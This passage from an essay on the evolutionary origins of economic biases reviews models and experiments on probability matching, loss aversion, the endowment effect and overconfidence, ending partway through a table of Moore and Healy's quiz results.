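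Pattern-seeking is a more serious alternative explanation. People who think the sequence has a pattern will switch between the stars to follow it. They have more reason to look for one when a correct guess earns two virtual dollars more than a wrong guess, rather than one dollar more. In a survey after the game, 44% of participants said they had found a pattern, although there was none. One described a ratio of Jolies to Pitts that rose to about seven to one and then fell again. People who reported a pattern randomised more, and so did people who had taken classes in probability and statistics. Lo and colleagues suggest that they may have been trying to "beat the game".

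The difference between the designs also appeared only among the three-quarters of participants who said they had used a strategy (*z* = 2.489). Among those who said they had not, it was practically zero. Lo and colleagues accept that this supports theories of pattern-seeking, but only about 17 people said they had no strategy, too few to rule out a moderate effect in that group.

A small change to the game could distinguish between the two explanations. If a correct guess earned three virtual dollars and a wrong one earned one, being right would still be worth two dollars more than being wrong, as in the two-or-nothing designs, so pattern-seekers would have no extra reason to change their behaviour. But the binary choice model predicts that people would choose the more frequent star 90% of the time instead of 70%, because a wrong guess would no longer leave them with nothing.

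### Ten cents and the next generation

A virtual dollar was worth five cents, so a correct guess earned ten cents. Brennan and Lo had already pointed out in 2011 that if prizes are small compared with what people own, both choices have the same effect on reproduction, so selection favours neither. Lo and colleagues call it an extreme simplification to assume that only payoffs in the game determine reproductive success.

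If the number of offspring rises in proportion to money, and participants add 7.5 cents or more of what they already own to each payoff, the best rule in all four designs is to choose the more frequent star every time. The model therefore predicts matching only if people react to the game's payoffs as though they had nothing else. People might do so, since brains may respond to gains and losses without adding up total wealth, but this is an extra assumption that the experiment did not test.

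The experiment also did not test the difference between systematic and idiosyncratic risk. Every participant had a separate random sequence, so all the risk was idiosyncratic. Lo and colleagues think that people may have matched because they applied preferences formed under systematic risk to the wrong environment. Researchers could test this by comparing people who share one sequence, and so win and lose together, with people who each have their own. If both groups randomise equally, the rule may not depend on the type of risk, as the misfire account requires, but pattern-seeking would predict the same result.

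Robson and Orr (2021), in *Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity*, use a similar evolutionary argument to explain why people invest less in shares than their caution in other settings would suggest. Their model predicts that people are more averse to systematic risk, such as a stock market crash that hits many people at once, than to idiosyncratic risk. This explanation works only if people treat the two kinds of risk differently, but Lo and colleagues suggest that people can't necessarily tell them apart in everyday decisions. Both could be right if people recognise shared risk in a stock market but not in a guessing game, though that would need separate evidence.

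### More than one choice per life

The model's result depends on the assumption that each animal makes only one choice in its life. Suppose an animal instead makes 200 choices between *a* and *b*, with new weather each time, and has one two-hundredth of the usual number of offspring from each. If it always chooses *a*, it will have close to 1.8 offspring in almost every lifetime, because the good and bad weather largely cancel out. Always choosing *a* is then the best rule again. So the model does not predict that one person should match over 200 guesses, unless each guess triggers a rule that evolved for rare and momentous choices.

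The winning type can also consist of individuals who each always make the same choice. If 60% of a type's offspring always choose *a* and the other 40% always choose *b*, the type grows just as fast as if each individual chose randomly with those probabilities, provided that each parent has offspring of both kinds. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, show that a population whose members differ in risk aversion can produce the choices that maximise long-run growth. Biologists call this spreading of risk bet-hedging. According to *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, it may help explain why animals with the same genes and environment still differ from one another. An experiment on bet-hedging in people might therefore look for stable differences between individuals instead of inconsistency within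 each one.

Continuous reproduction is an even greater challenge to the model. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) replaces separate generations with continuous births and deaths. A population then changes by only a small percentage in any short period, and variation in such small changes has little effect on total growth. Growing by 1% and then 3% gives a factor of 1.0403, compared with 1.0404 for growing by 2% twice. Heller and Robson (2021) explain that systematic risk becomes equivalent to idiosyncratic risk in this setting if birth and death rates do not depend on age. Robatto and Szentes treat natural disasters separately, because these can kill a large part of the population at once.

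Human birth and death rates do depend on age, so the difference between the two kinds of risk can return, but not always in the direction Brennan and Lo need. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, find conditions under which systematic variation in fertility slows population growth when it affects older parents but speeds it up when it affects younger ones. A theory that explains human risk aversion by systematic risk therefore has to specify which ages the risk affected and whether it was a gradual variation in births or a sudden disaster.

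### Small populations and changing environments

The formula for long-run growth also assumes that populations are very large. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) simulated populations with a maximum size. Some individuals multiplied quickly in good conditions but died quickly in bad ones, while others did both slowly. The population grew fastest when about 80% of newborns were the fast kind, but it was least likely to die out when almost none were. Populations limited to 100 individuals evolved a mixture between these two, while large populations evolved towards the mixture that grew fastest. If human risk preferences evolved in small, isolated groups, Brennan and Lo's formula may predict too much risk-taking.

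The assumption of exact inheritance is easier to relax. In *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (2018), Brennan, Lo and Zhang let a small fraction of offspring differ from their parents. Types that do badly then never vanish for good, because the successful types keep producing a few of them. As long as the odds stay the same from one generation to the next, this variation slows growth, since some offspring end up with a worse rule than their parents had.

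Mutation becomes useful when the odds change. Brennan and colleagues consider an environment that alternates between two regimes, where *b* always fails in one and *a* always fails in the other. A population that does not mutate soon dies out. The best mutation rate is one divided by the average length of a regime in generations, or 5% if regimes last 20 generations on average and 1% if they last 100. In further simulations, the best rate was zero when similar behaviour did well in both regimes, and it could fall almost to zero when one regime was much shorter than the other.

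Brennan and colleagues call behaviours that don't suit the current regime "irrational", and conclude that a changeable environment needs more irrationality. The word is misleading here. Individuals that follow the wrong rule for the current regime may help their descendants, but they are not following a rule that used to work. Some have inherited a random change that never helped any of their ancestors. The result helps explain why a population keeps a variety of rules, but not why most of its members would share a bias in the same direction.

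### Is this group selection?

An individual of the *f* = 0.6 type that chooses *b* has fewer offspring on average than if it had chosen *a*, but its type as a whole does better than any other. This looks like a sacrifice for the good of the group. The biologists Cooper and Kaplan interpreted such coin-flipping as a form of altruism, and Brennan and Lo described their result as a primitive form of group selection. Most biologists are wary of explanations in which traits spread because they benefit groups at their members' expense.

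*Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) argues that ordinary selection among inherited rules is enough to produce the model's result, without a separate theory of group selection. Individuals who have the same traits and face the same risks look like a group because they succeed and fail together, but they don't need to help one another, live near one another or even interact.

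Another biologist, Alan Grafen, disputed the altruistic interpretation by measuring fitness as an individual's expected share of the next generation instead of its expected number of offspring. When 60% of a population chooses *a*, the average individual has 1.8 offspring if *a* succeeds and 1.2 if *b* does. An individual whose choice succeeds has three offspring, which is 1.67 times the average if that choice was *a* and 2.5 times the average if it was *b*. Choosing *a* therefore gives an individual a 60% chance of 1.67 times the average, and choosing *b* gives it a 40% chance of 2.5 times the average. Both have an expected value of 1, so choosing *b* does not lower an individual's expected share of the next generation.

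## Loss aversion

Brennan and Lo say their model can also explain loss aversion, but they use the term for a different pattern than most economists do. Researchers often discuss four effects under this heading, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

### Loss aversion and three related effects

Economists usually measure loss aversion with a coefficient called λ (lambda). It comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 as a more realistic account of risky choice than expected utility. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, use the following formulas for an amount *x*:

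value of gaining *x* = *x*^ρ

value of losing *x* = −λ*x*^ρ

People with λ above 1 are loss averse, and people with λ below 1 are loss tolerant, or gain-seeking. If λ = 2 and ρ = 1, an even chance of winning or losing $100 has a value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −50, so the person turns it down. With the possible loss still at $100, they would take the bet only if the prize were more than $200.

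The reflection effect is the tendency to avoid risk over gains and take risks over losses. It occurs when ρ (rho) is below 1, meaning that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Suppose ρ = 0.5 and λ = 1, so the person is not loss averse. A sure gain of $100 is then worth 10 and an even chance of gaining $200 is worth about 7.1, so the person takes the sure gain. If the same amounts are losses, the values are −10 and about −7.1, so the person gambles. Someone with λ = 2 and ρ = 1 is loss averse but is indifferent between the sure amount and the gamble for both gains and losses.

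*Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* (Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos, 2008) describes the endowment effect as demanding a higher price for goods one owns than for equally preferred goods one does not yet own. Loss aversion is the standard explanation, because an owner who sells a mug loses it. The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker have criticised this kind of inference. People who keep a mug avoid a loss, but they also avoid taking any action, so inertia would produce the same result.

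The disposition effect is the tendency of investors to sell shares that have risen since they bought them and keep shares that have fallen. The reflection effect could explain it if investors use the purchase price as their reference point. For someone who paid $100 for a share, selling at $80 makes a loss of $20 certain, while keeping the share is a gamble that might undo the loss. Selling at $120 makes a gain of $20 certain. But investors may also keep a fallen share because they expect its price to recover, which doesn't depend on how much losses hurt.

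Lo's rogue trader, who doubles his bets to win back his losses, illustrates the part of the reflection effect in which people take more risks when facing losses. Strong loss aversion (a high λ) without the reflection effect would give him no special reason to do this.

### The survival argument

The usual evolutionary explanation of loss aversion is that our ancestors often had barely enough to eat. In *Economic Decision Biases and Fundamental Motivations*, Li, Kenrick and colleagues argue that losing food could have meant starvation for most of human history, so it mattered more than gaining a little extra.

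Suppose a forager needs 10 units of food to survive and can accept or refuse an even bet of plus or minus 4.

| Food before the bet | Chance of survival if the forager refuses | Chance of survival if the forager accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 50% |
| 12 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

The forager with 12 units should refuse the bet, because losing would be fatal and winning wouldn't help. The forager with 8 should accept, because refusing would certainly be fatal. The bet makes no difference to whether the forager with 20 survives.

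So the argument supports loss aversion only when the forager is just above the 10 units it needs. Just below that line, only gains matter, which is the opposite of loss aversion. The line is also set by what the forager needs, whereas prospect theory usually puts the reference point at what a person already has.

A fixed habit of refusing could still have been useful. If foragers have 12 units on 80% of such occasions and 8 on the other 20%, those who always refuse survive 80% of the time and those who always accept survive 50% of the time. But foragers who refuse at 12 and accept at 8 survive 90% of the time. Selection would therefore favour constant loss aversion only if our ancestors were usually above the line and could not easily tell from hunger when they had fallen below it, which seems a lot to assume.

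A saver far above subsistence gains nothing from refusing favorable bets or from taking risks to escape a loss. Suppose this saver has 1,000 units, needs 10, and can repeatedly take a bet with an even chance of winning 6 or losing 4. With λ = 2 and ρ = 1, the saver values each bet at 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 × 4 = −1 and refuses it. Refusing 100 such bets costs the saver 100 units on average, although losing all of them would still leave 600. A saver who accepts an even chance of losing 10 or nothing, to avoid a sure loss of 4, loses 5 on average instead of 4.

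If loss aversion did evolve among foragers living just above starvation, the saver's refusal would be a clear misfire, because the saver is further from starvation than they were.

### Brennan and Lo's S-shaped curve

Brennan and Lo replace the sharp line between life and death with a curve that relates a person's total wealth to their number of offspring. Their three main assumptions are that more wealth never means fewer offspring, that people below a subsistence level have none, and that the number of offspring has an upper limit regardless of wealth. They show that the curve must therefore bend upwards at low levels of wealth and flatten out at high levels, like a stretched S.

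Suppose 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units of wealth lead to 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4.5 offspring. A sure 40 units gives 4 offspring, while an even chance of 30 or 50 gives 3.75 on average, so the sure option is better. A sure 20 gives only 1, while an even chance of 10 or 30 gives 1.5 on average, so the gamble is better. If large gains take people to the upper part of the curve and large losses take them to the lower part, the result is the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses.

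Brennan and Lo call this loss aversion, but the curve does not by itself make people more sensitive to losses than to gains. Someone with 20 units loses 1 child's worth of wealth by losing 10 units and gains 2 children's worth by winning 10. For someone with 40 units, the loss matters more than the gain (1 against 0.5), but this is ordinary risk aversion. On a smooth curve, risk aversion almost disappears when the bet is small, whereas a person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) refuses even a one-dollar bet at even odds.

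Their main example comes from classes of MBA students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who made two choices:

- a 25% chance of winning $1 million, or a sure gain of $240,000;
- a 75% chance of losing $1 million, or a sure loss of $750,000.

The vast majority took the sure gain, but nearly everyone gambled when facing a loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240,000 and a 75% chance of losing $760,000. The opposite choices have the same odds but are $10,000 better in either case, with a gain of $250,000 or a loss of $750,000.

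Brennan and Lo write that this is true however the lotteries turn out, but in a footnote they limit the claim to perfectly correlated lotteries. If the lotteries are independent, a student with the popular pair could avoid the million-dollar loss while another student fails to win the million-dollar prize, leaving the first student much better off. The average difference is still $10,000. All of it comes from caution over gains, because the two options in the second choice lose the same amount on average.

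The choices were hypothetical. Students did not show the pattern when the amounts were smaller, and Brennan and Lo think this supports their theory, which applies only when the stakes are large. But the theory does not explain the many experiments that find loss aversion when people can lose only a few dollars.

The theory also implies that people's choices should depend on their total wealth, so the same bet may attract a poor person and put off a rich one. Brennan and Lo suggest that this is one reason experiments disagree, because researchers usually offer everyone the same amounts of money without knowing how much those amounts matter to each person.

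### Is loss aversion a stable rule?

Calling loss aversion a misfire assumes that it comes from a stable rule. The evidence for loss aversion looks solid on average. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of a study's design were strongly related to the size of its estimate.

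Other reviews found less loss aversion. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares the result with two of them. A review of 17 lottery studies put λ at 1.31, and a review of 33 studies of consumers' brand choices put it at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at 2.25 in 1992. With λ at 1.31, a person would accept a 50-50 bet to win $132 or lose $100, but with λ at 2.25 the prize would have to be more than $225.

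Individuals' loss aversion can also vary widely around a mean of about 2. Chapman and colleagues offered a representative sample of 1,000 people in the US an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Although the bet loses a dollar on average, 60% took it. Among 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh, only 28% did. Economists whom the researchers surveyed had predicted 31% for the students and 30% for the general population.

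Fondness for gambling alone does not explain why the Americans took the bet. When neither option involved a loss, only 39% of the same sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90. Chapman and colleagues then estimated each person's λ with a series of questions, choosing each question based on the person's earlier answers. In three measurements on representative samples, 57%, 47% and 55% of people were loss tolerant, compared with 32%, 22% and 16% of students.

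Most earlier experiments used students, which may explain why they found so much loss aversion. Some also made loss tolerance hard to detect. Chapman and colleagues mention a large survey with a median λ of 2.38 in which participants considered 56 lotteries. None of the lotteries lost money on average, so the survey could not identify people who would have accepted one that did.

Loss aversion also depends on the range of amounts on offer. By varying the ranges of gains and losses that participants saw, the psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart could produce loss aversion, equal sensitivity to gains and losses, or the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest that people judge an amount by comparing it with others they have encountered. If the largest loss on offer is $20 and the largest gain is $40, losing $20 is the worst possible outcome, while winning $20 is only a middling gain.

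If they are right, λ may not be a rule. The stable rule would be to compare amounts with other recent amounts, and loss aversion would appear wherever people are used to larger gains than losses. The earlier environment would then be the last few minutes of an experiment or the last few years of someone's bank transactions, and there would be no need to look for it in our evolutionary past.

However, individuals do seem to differ consistently in their loss aversion. Chapman and colleagues found that λ was as stable over six months as measures of risk aversion and patience. Loss-tolerant people held more of their assets in shares, gambled more and had suffered more financial shocks. They also had fewer assets overall, though this could be a result of their gambling and not its cause.

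Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, tested whether such differences predict behaviour in a second task. They ran two experiments with a total of 1,524 participants. In one, 500 students said how many lines of blurry Greek text they would copy at various rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, such as 20 cents a line, and others were uncertain, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. Loss-averse people should offer to do less at the uncertain rate, because every extra line widens the gap between the higher and lower possible payments.

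The same students then chose how much to work when they had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a line. Otherwise, they would receive either $20 or nothing, however much they had done. The overall chance of receiving the $20 was 45% in one version and 5% in the other. A conventional rational worker should try equally hard in both versions, because an extra line earns the same in each. But if people use their expectations as a reference point, those who expect $20 may see lower earnings as a loss. Loss-averse people should then work harder in the version with the better chance of $20, and gain-seeking people should work less.

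About three quarters of participants across the two experiments were loss averse and one quarter gain-seeking, and the measure from the first task predicted how people responded in the second. In one experiment, gain-seekers moved in the opposite direction from loss-averse participants, as the theory predicts, but in the other they moved in the same direction by a smaller amount. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that expectations matter but do not explain everything.

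The evidence therefore supports the first premise better for individuals than for the species. Many people have a fairly stable attitude to losses, but it is not always loss aversion, which counts against the idea that everyone inherited the same rule. Selection can maintain a mixture of rules, as it does in some versions of Brennan and Lo's model, but someone would then have to explain why this particular mixture did well. Loss aversion was also more common among people with high cognitive ability, contrary to Kanazawa's prediction that biases weaken with intelligence.

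### Fear and romance

A stable rule can produce different behaviour in different situations. Li and colleagues propose that loss aversion helped our ancestors avoid danger but not attract partners, especially in the case of men, who could gain more by taking risks to stand out. If so, thinking about danger should increase loss aversion, and thinking about romance should reduce it in men.

In the first experiment, 170 students read a story of about 800 words. Some imagined a romantic day with an attractive stranger, while others imagined looking for a household item and finding it. The students then said how much they would pay to improve their position in seven areas of life, such as status and physical safety, or to avoid an equal decline. Men who had read the romantic story were less loss averse than men who had read the other story (*p* = 0.011). There was no significant difference among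 women.

In the second experiment, 113 students said how happy or unhappy they would be to gain or lose sums from $50 to $50,000, and the pattern was the same. The third, with 211 students, used sums of up to $400 and added a story about being alone at night when an intruder enters the house. Men and women who read that story were more loss averse than those in the control group (*p* = 0.020). The romantic story again reduced loss aversion in men, but only just significantly (*p* = 0.047).

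These experiments are small. The second divided its participants into eight groups averaging 14 people, and the third into twelve groups of about 18. In both, different people rated the gains and the losses, so Li and colleagues could compare only group averages. None of the participants stood to lose money.

If the results hold up, they support a flexible rule, and it would be harder to argue that such a rule misfires. People who become cautious when they hear an intruder are responding to a real threat. The rule would misfire if a fall in share prices set off the same response in someone who is in no danger, as Lo argues it does. The experiments show that fear of an intruder can affect feelings about money, but they did not test whether losing money makes people react as though they were in danger. They also don't show whether the response evolved to deal with threats, since people might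 learn from experience to be careful when they are frightened.

### Monkeys that trade

If capuchin monkeys are loss averse too, the trait may be very old, because their ancestors and ours separated about 35 million years ago. In *Nonhuman gamblers*, Paglieri, Addessi and colleagues (2014) review experiments in which capuchins exchanged tokens for food with one of two human traders. The monkeys behaved sensibly in simple cases. When one trader started to give twice as much food per token, they traded with that trader more often.

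In a 2006 experiment with five capuchins, one trader showed a single piece of apple and half the time added a second. The other showed two pieces and half the time removed one. Both gave 1.5 pieces on average, but in 71% of trades the monkeys chose the trader who sometimes added a piece. In another experiment, both traders always handed over one piece, but one showed a single piece and the other showed two and took one away. In 79% of trades, the monkeys avoided the trader who took a piece away.

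These choices suggest that the capuchins compared what they got with what they had first seen, but that alone does not show loss aversion. In the first experiment, one trader offered a half chance of a gain and the other a half chance of a loss, and both gave the capuchins a reason to prefer the first trader. In the second, their only reason to prefer one trader was a certain loss with the other. If the certain loss influenced their choices more than the half chances of a gain and a loss combined, then a loss must matter more to them than an equal gain.

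The difference between 71% and 79% was statistically significant for the five monkeys together (*p* = 0.023), but not for any one of them. All five did the experiments in the same order. In both experiments they preferred the trader who showed one piece, so extra practice might have strengthened the preference.

Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) instead attributed the results to differences in how long the animals had to wait for food, based on three experiments with monkeys and humans. A trader who has to take a piece away before handing over the rest is slower than one who doesn't. This explanation fits the second of the earlier experiments well. It fits the first less obviously, because both traders changed the amount half the time, but it could still apply if removing a piece delayed the food more than adding one.

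Later work tested the reflection effect directly. Capuchins could choose between a trader who always gave two pieces and one who gave either one or three. When both traders first showed three pieces, so that two looked like a loss, the monkeys preferred the gamble. When both first showed one, the monkeys preferred the safe trader, though less strongly. But Silberberg and other researchers found no reflection effect when they used the same procedure with adult humans. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the humans may have been bored or embarrassed by trading with the experimenters repeatedly. That is plausible, but if the procedure does not detect the effect in humans, who are known to show it, it's hard to be sure what it detects in monkeys.

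Even clear evidence of loss aversion in capuchins would support only part of the misfire account. It could show that the trait is ancient, which would make learning from modern markets a less likely explanation, but it would not show that the trait helped capuchins or their ancestors survive.

### Hunter-gatherers who trade freely

The second premise is that the rule did well in an earlier environment. Nobody can observe our ancestors, but the Hadza of northern Tanzania live partly as our ancestors are thought to have lived, by hunting, gathering plants and collecting honey. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, tested 91 Hadza adults from camps around Lake Eyasi. About half lived near a village often visited by safari tourists, to whom they sold bows and arrows. The rest lived where tourists rarely went.

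The researchers adapted a well-known experiment in which people received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had, whichever it was, although people who could choose freely were evenly split. Each Hadza participant received one of two packets of biscuits and could swap it for the other, then did the same with two lighters. Since the researchers assigned the items at random, about half of the participants should have swapped if ownership made no difference.

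People in the isolated camps swapped 53% of the time, compared with 25% in the camps near the village. The 95% confidence interval for the isolated camps ran from 43% to 64%, so a slight endowment effect is possible there, but it would be much smaller than the one near the village.

Apicella and colleagues considered several other explanations for the difference between the two regions. People attached to their possessions might have moved closer to the village, but only 3.8% of social ties in the compared camps crossed the lake, which suggests that few people had moved across it. Participants might also have kept an item because they were already holding it or thought the experimenter had chosen it for them. But the difference remained in a version where the researchers left both items on the ground and tossed a coin to decide which one belonged to the participant. Familiarity with the goods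 does not explain the difference well either, because within each region, people's willingness to swap did not depend on how far they lived from the village.

The endowment effect was absent from the isolated Hadza camps and present where people had more contact with tourists and markets. This is the opposite of what a simple ancestral account predicts. If attachment to possessions were an old foraging rule that misfires in markets, isolated foragers should have it, and those who start to trade should keep it. Apicella and colleagues conclude that early humans probably did not have the endowment effect, to the extent that the Hadza are a good model for them.

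The Hadza study does not conclude that markets cause the endowment effect. Hadza near the village also saw new goods, met Westerners, and encountered paid work and different ideas about ownership, and the study cannot separate these influences. More trade also does not always strengthen the effect, since experienced sports-card traders in an earlier study did not show it.

The tendency could still have an ancient origin. Apicella and colleagues suggest that it may be older than humans and that Hadza culture may suppress it. The Hadza own little, and if someone has two knives, others will demand one, so there is not much point in becoming attached to things. But anyone who defends an ancient origin this way gives up the claim that the rule did well in the environment of human foragers, and would have to look for an earlier environment. The evidence from other apes is inconsistent. Some studies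 found an endowment effect in chimpanzees for food but not for toys, and one found none in orangutans even for food.

The survival argument faces a weaker challenge than the endowment effect does, because swapping one packet of biscuits for another puts nobody at risk of starvation. But Hadza food sharing raises a different problem for it. The Hadza do not store food, and they divide what they bring back almost equally among a camp of about 30 people. Suppose 30 foragers each have 12 units of food, need 10, and take an independent bet with even odds to win or lose 4 units. If they keep their own food, about half starve. If they share it equally, the camp runs short only if at least 23 lose, which has a probability of about 0.3%. Sharing removes most of the reason for individual caution, except about disasters such as drought that affect everyone at once.

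A more direct test would offer foragers a choice between a dependable source of food and a variable one with the same average yield, when a poor yield would affect the whole camp. If the survival argument is right, they should choose the dependable source when they have slightly more than they need and the variable one when they have slightly less. If they were equally cautious in both cases, they would be following the kind of fixed rule that could lead a wealthy saver to choose badly, but that rule would already have failed the foragers whenever food ran short.

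## Overconfidence

Overconfident people overrate their chances, so they can accept bets that lose money on average. This is the opposite of the mistake loss-averse people make when they turn down bets that would make them money on average. Like loss aversion, overconfidence refers to several different things.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) divides overconfidence into overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. People overestimate themselves when they think they performed better than they did. They overplace themselves when they rank themselves too high compared with others. They show overprecision when they are too sure that their beliefs are accurate.

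A person can have any one of these kinds of overconfidence without the others. Suppose Anna gets 3 questions right on a ten-question quiz and the average student gets 4. She thinks she got 5 and the average student got 6. She overestimates her score but doesn't overplace herself, because she correctly believes she finished one point below average. On another ten-question quiz, Ben gets 9 right and knows it, but he thinks the average was 6 when it was also 9. He overplaces himself without overestimating his score. Carla's guesses about her own and other people's scores are too low as often as they are too high. But the ranges that she is 90% sure contain the right score do so only half the time, so she is overprecise.

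Many experiments can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Researchers often ask how sure people are of a particular answer, such as "absinthe is a liqueur." Someone who is 90% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time both overestimates their performance and is too sure of what they know. Moore and Healy found that about 74% of studies of overestimation used this method.

### A contest between two rivals

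*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2011) uses a model to show how overrating oneself could evolve. Two individuals want the same resource, worth *r*, and each decides whether to claim it. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses an amount *c*, and the stronger one gets the resource. If neither does, neither gets anything.

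Each individual claims the resource when it believes it is the stronger of the two. It overrates its own ability by an inherited amount *k* (or underrates it, if *k* is negative), and it sees its rival's ability only with some random error. It therefore makes a claim when

own ability + *k* > rival's ability + error.

Suppose the resource is worth 2 and a fight subtracts 1 from an individual's payoff. An individual is slightly weaker than its rival, but the rival misjudges it and stays away half the time. Claiming the resource then brings 2 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 0.5. An individual that knew it was weaker would leave and get nothing. The advantage of overconfidence depends on the rival's mistakes. If everyone could judge rivals perfectly, the stronger one would never back down, and overconfidence would only lead to lost fights.

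For a full numerical case, suppose that the difference in ability between two rivals follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each individual misjudges its rival by 1 unit, upwards or downwards with equal probability, and overconfident individuals overrate themselves by 1 unit. The average payoffs per encounter are then:

| | Against accurate rivals | Against overconfident rivals |
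|---|---|---|
| Accurate individual | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident individual | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Overconfident individuals earn more than accurate ones against either kind of rival, so overconfidence spreads. But once everyone is overconfident, they earn 0.52 each, less than the 0.66 they would earn if all were accurate, because they fight in 48% of encounters instead of 17%.

When errors have a fixed size, as in this example, Johnson and Fowler find that overconfidence beats accuracy if *r*/*c* is above 3/2. When errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold is about 0.7. If the harm from a fight far exceeds the value of the resource, selection favours underconfidence. Suppose *c* rises to 10 in the example and everyone underrates themselves by 1 unit. Each then gains 0.52 per encounter, while an accurate newcomer would lose 0.02 and an overconfident one would gain only 0.05.

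The model explains overestimation, because individuals add *k* to their own ability. It also explains overplacement, because they don't add it to their rivals' ability. It doesn't explain overprecision, because Johnson and Fowler assume, rather than derive, that individuals treat a noisy impression of their rival as exact.

Like error management, the model explains biased actions better than it explains false beliefs. An individual that judged its own strength accurately would behave exactly like an overconfident one if it claimed the resource whenever its rival seemed less than *k* units stronger.

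Bluffing is another way to act boldly without holding false beliefs. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (2016) models contests in which individuals can overrate their own strength, exaggerate it to others, or both. Bluffing tends to evolve to a higher level than overconfidence, although it is less resistant to punishment. An individual that can scare off rivals while knowing its true strength has less reason to deceive itself.

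### Persuasion and status

The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. In their theory, people who believe their own exaggerations are more convincing than people who bluff, because a bluffer has a lie to hide and may hesitate or look nervous.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether people become more confident when they expect to persuade others. In their first experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test, and half were then told that they could later earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being among the top two in a group of four, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. Accurate estimates would average 50%. People who expected to persuade someone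 gave an average of 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the rest (*p* = 0.049). This difference is no longer significant if one person who estimated 5% is excluded, but a second experiment with 400 people found a larger one, 60.8% against 54.4% (*p* = 0.006).

The interviews tested whether the extra confidence was useful. Beforehand, a computer drew a coloured ball for each contestant, and the colour had a 75% chance of correctly indicating whether the contestant was in the top two. The misleading balls made some people more or less confident by chance. When a contestant's private estimate rose by one percentage point, the interviewers' estimates rose by 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). At that rate, the four to six points of extra confidence from expecting an interview would raise contestants' evaluations by only one or two points.

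In another version, the interviewers first took a short course in spotting lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected confidence to help more here, since self-deception should be most useful when lies are easy to catch, but the estimated effect was negative and not significant (*p* = 0.16). This is a problem for the theory, because confident people could also be persuasive simply because listeners like confidence.

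Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), including von Hippel, also found that people overestimate their performance more when they expect to persuade others, and that the added confidence makes them more persuasive. They also identified an intermediate step, in which participants who could look for information about their performance searched in a way that made good news more likely.

Cameron Anderson and colleagues suggested in 2012 that overconfidence helps people gain status. In one of their experiments, people they prompted to want status rated themselves higher on skills useful in business. Mayiwar and colleagues (2026), in *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence*, repeated another of their studies. According to FORRT's *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, an entry in an atlas of replications, desire for status predicted overconfidence with a coefficient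 of 0.19 on the original measure of desire and 0.31 on an alternative one. If these coefficients are in standard deviations, as is usual, the relationship is modest. The relationship also doesn't show that overconfident people gain status.

Both theories require an audience, but it could be a modern one. People could learn at school or at work that confidence impresses others. Participants who raised their estimates within minutes of hearing about a €15 prize were not following a fixed rule from an earlier environment, although they could still have inherited the tendency to respond to an audience.

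### Overconfidence without any advantage

Moore and Healy explain overestimation and overplacement without supposing that either was ever useful. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they partly fall back on what they expected beforehand. Their estimate of their own score is a weighted average:

estimated score = *w* × expected score + (1 − *w*) × impression of the score.

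The value of *w* should be larger when the impression is less reliable. It should be larger still when people estimate someone else's score, because they can judge only from their own experience of the quiz.

Suppose a student expects everyone, including herself, to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz. The quiz is very hard, and everyone gets 1. If the weight *w* on her prior expectation is 0.2 for her own score and 0.5 for other people's, and her impression of her own score is correct, she will estimate that she got 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 and that others got 3. She overestimates her score but thinks she did worse than others, when she did equally well. If the quiz is easy and everyone gets 9, she will estimate 8.2 for herself and 7 for others. She now underestimates her score but overplaces herself, thinking she did better than others. In both cases, she has made good use of the information she had.

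Moore and Healy tested this theory on 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University, who each took 18 ten-question quizzes. After each quiz, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The overplacement results account for the real difference between the two scores.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
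| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
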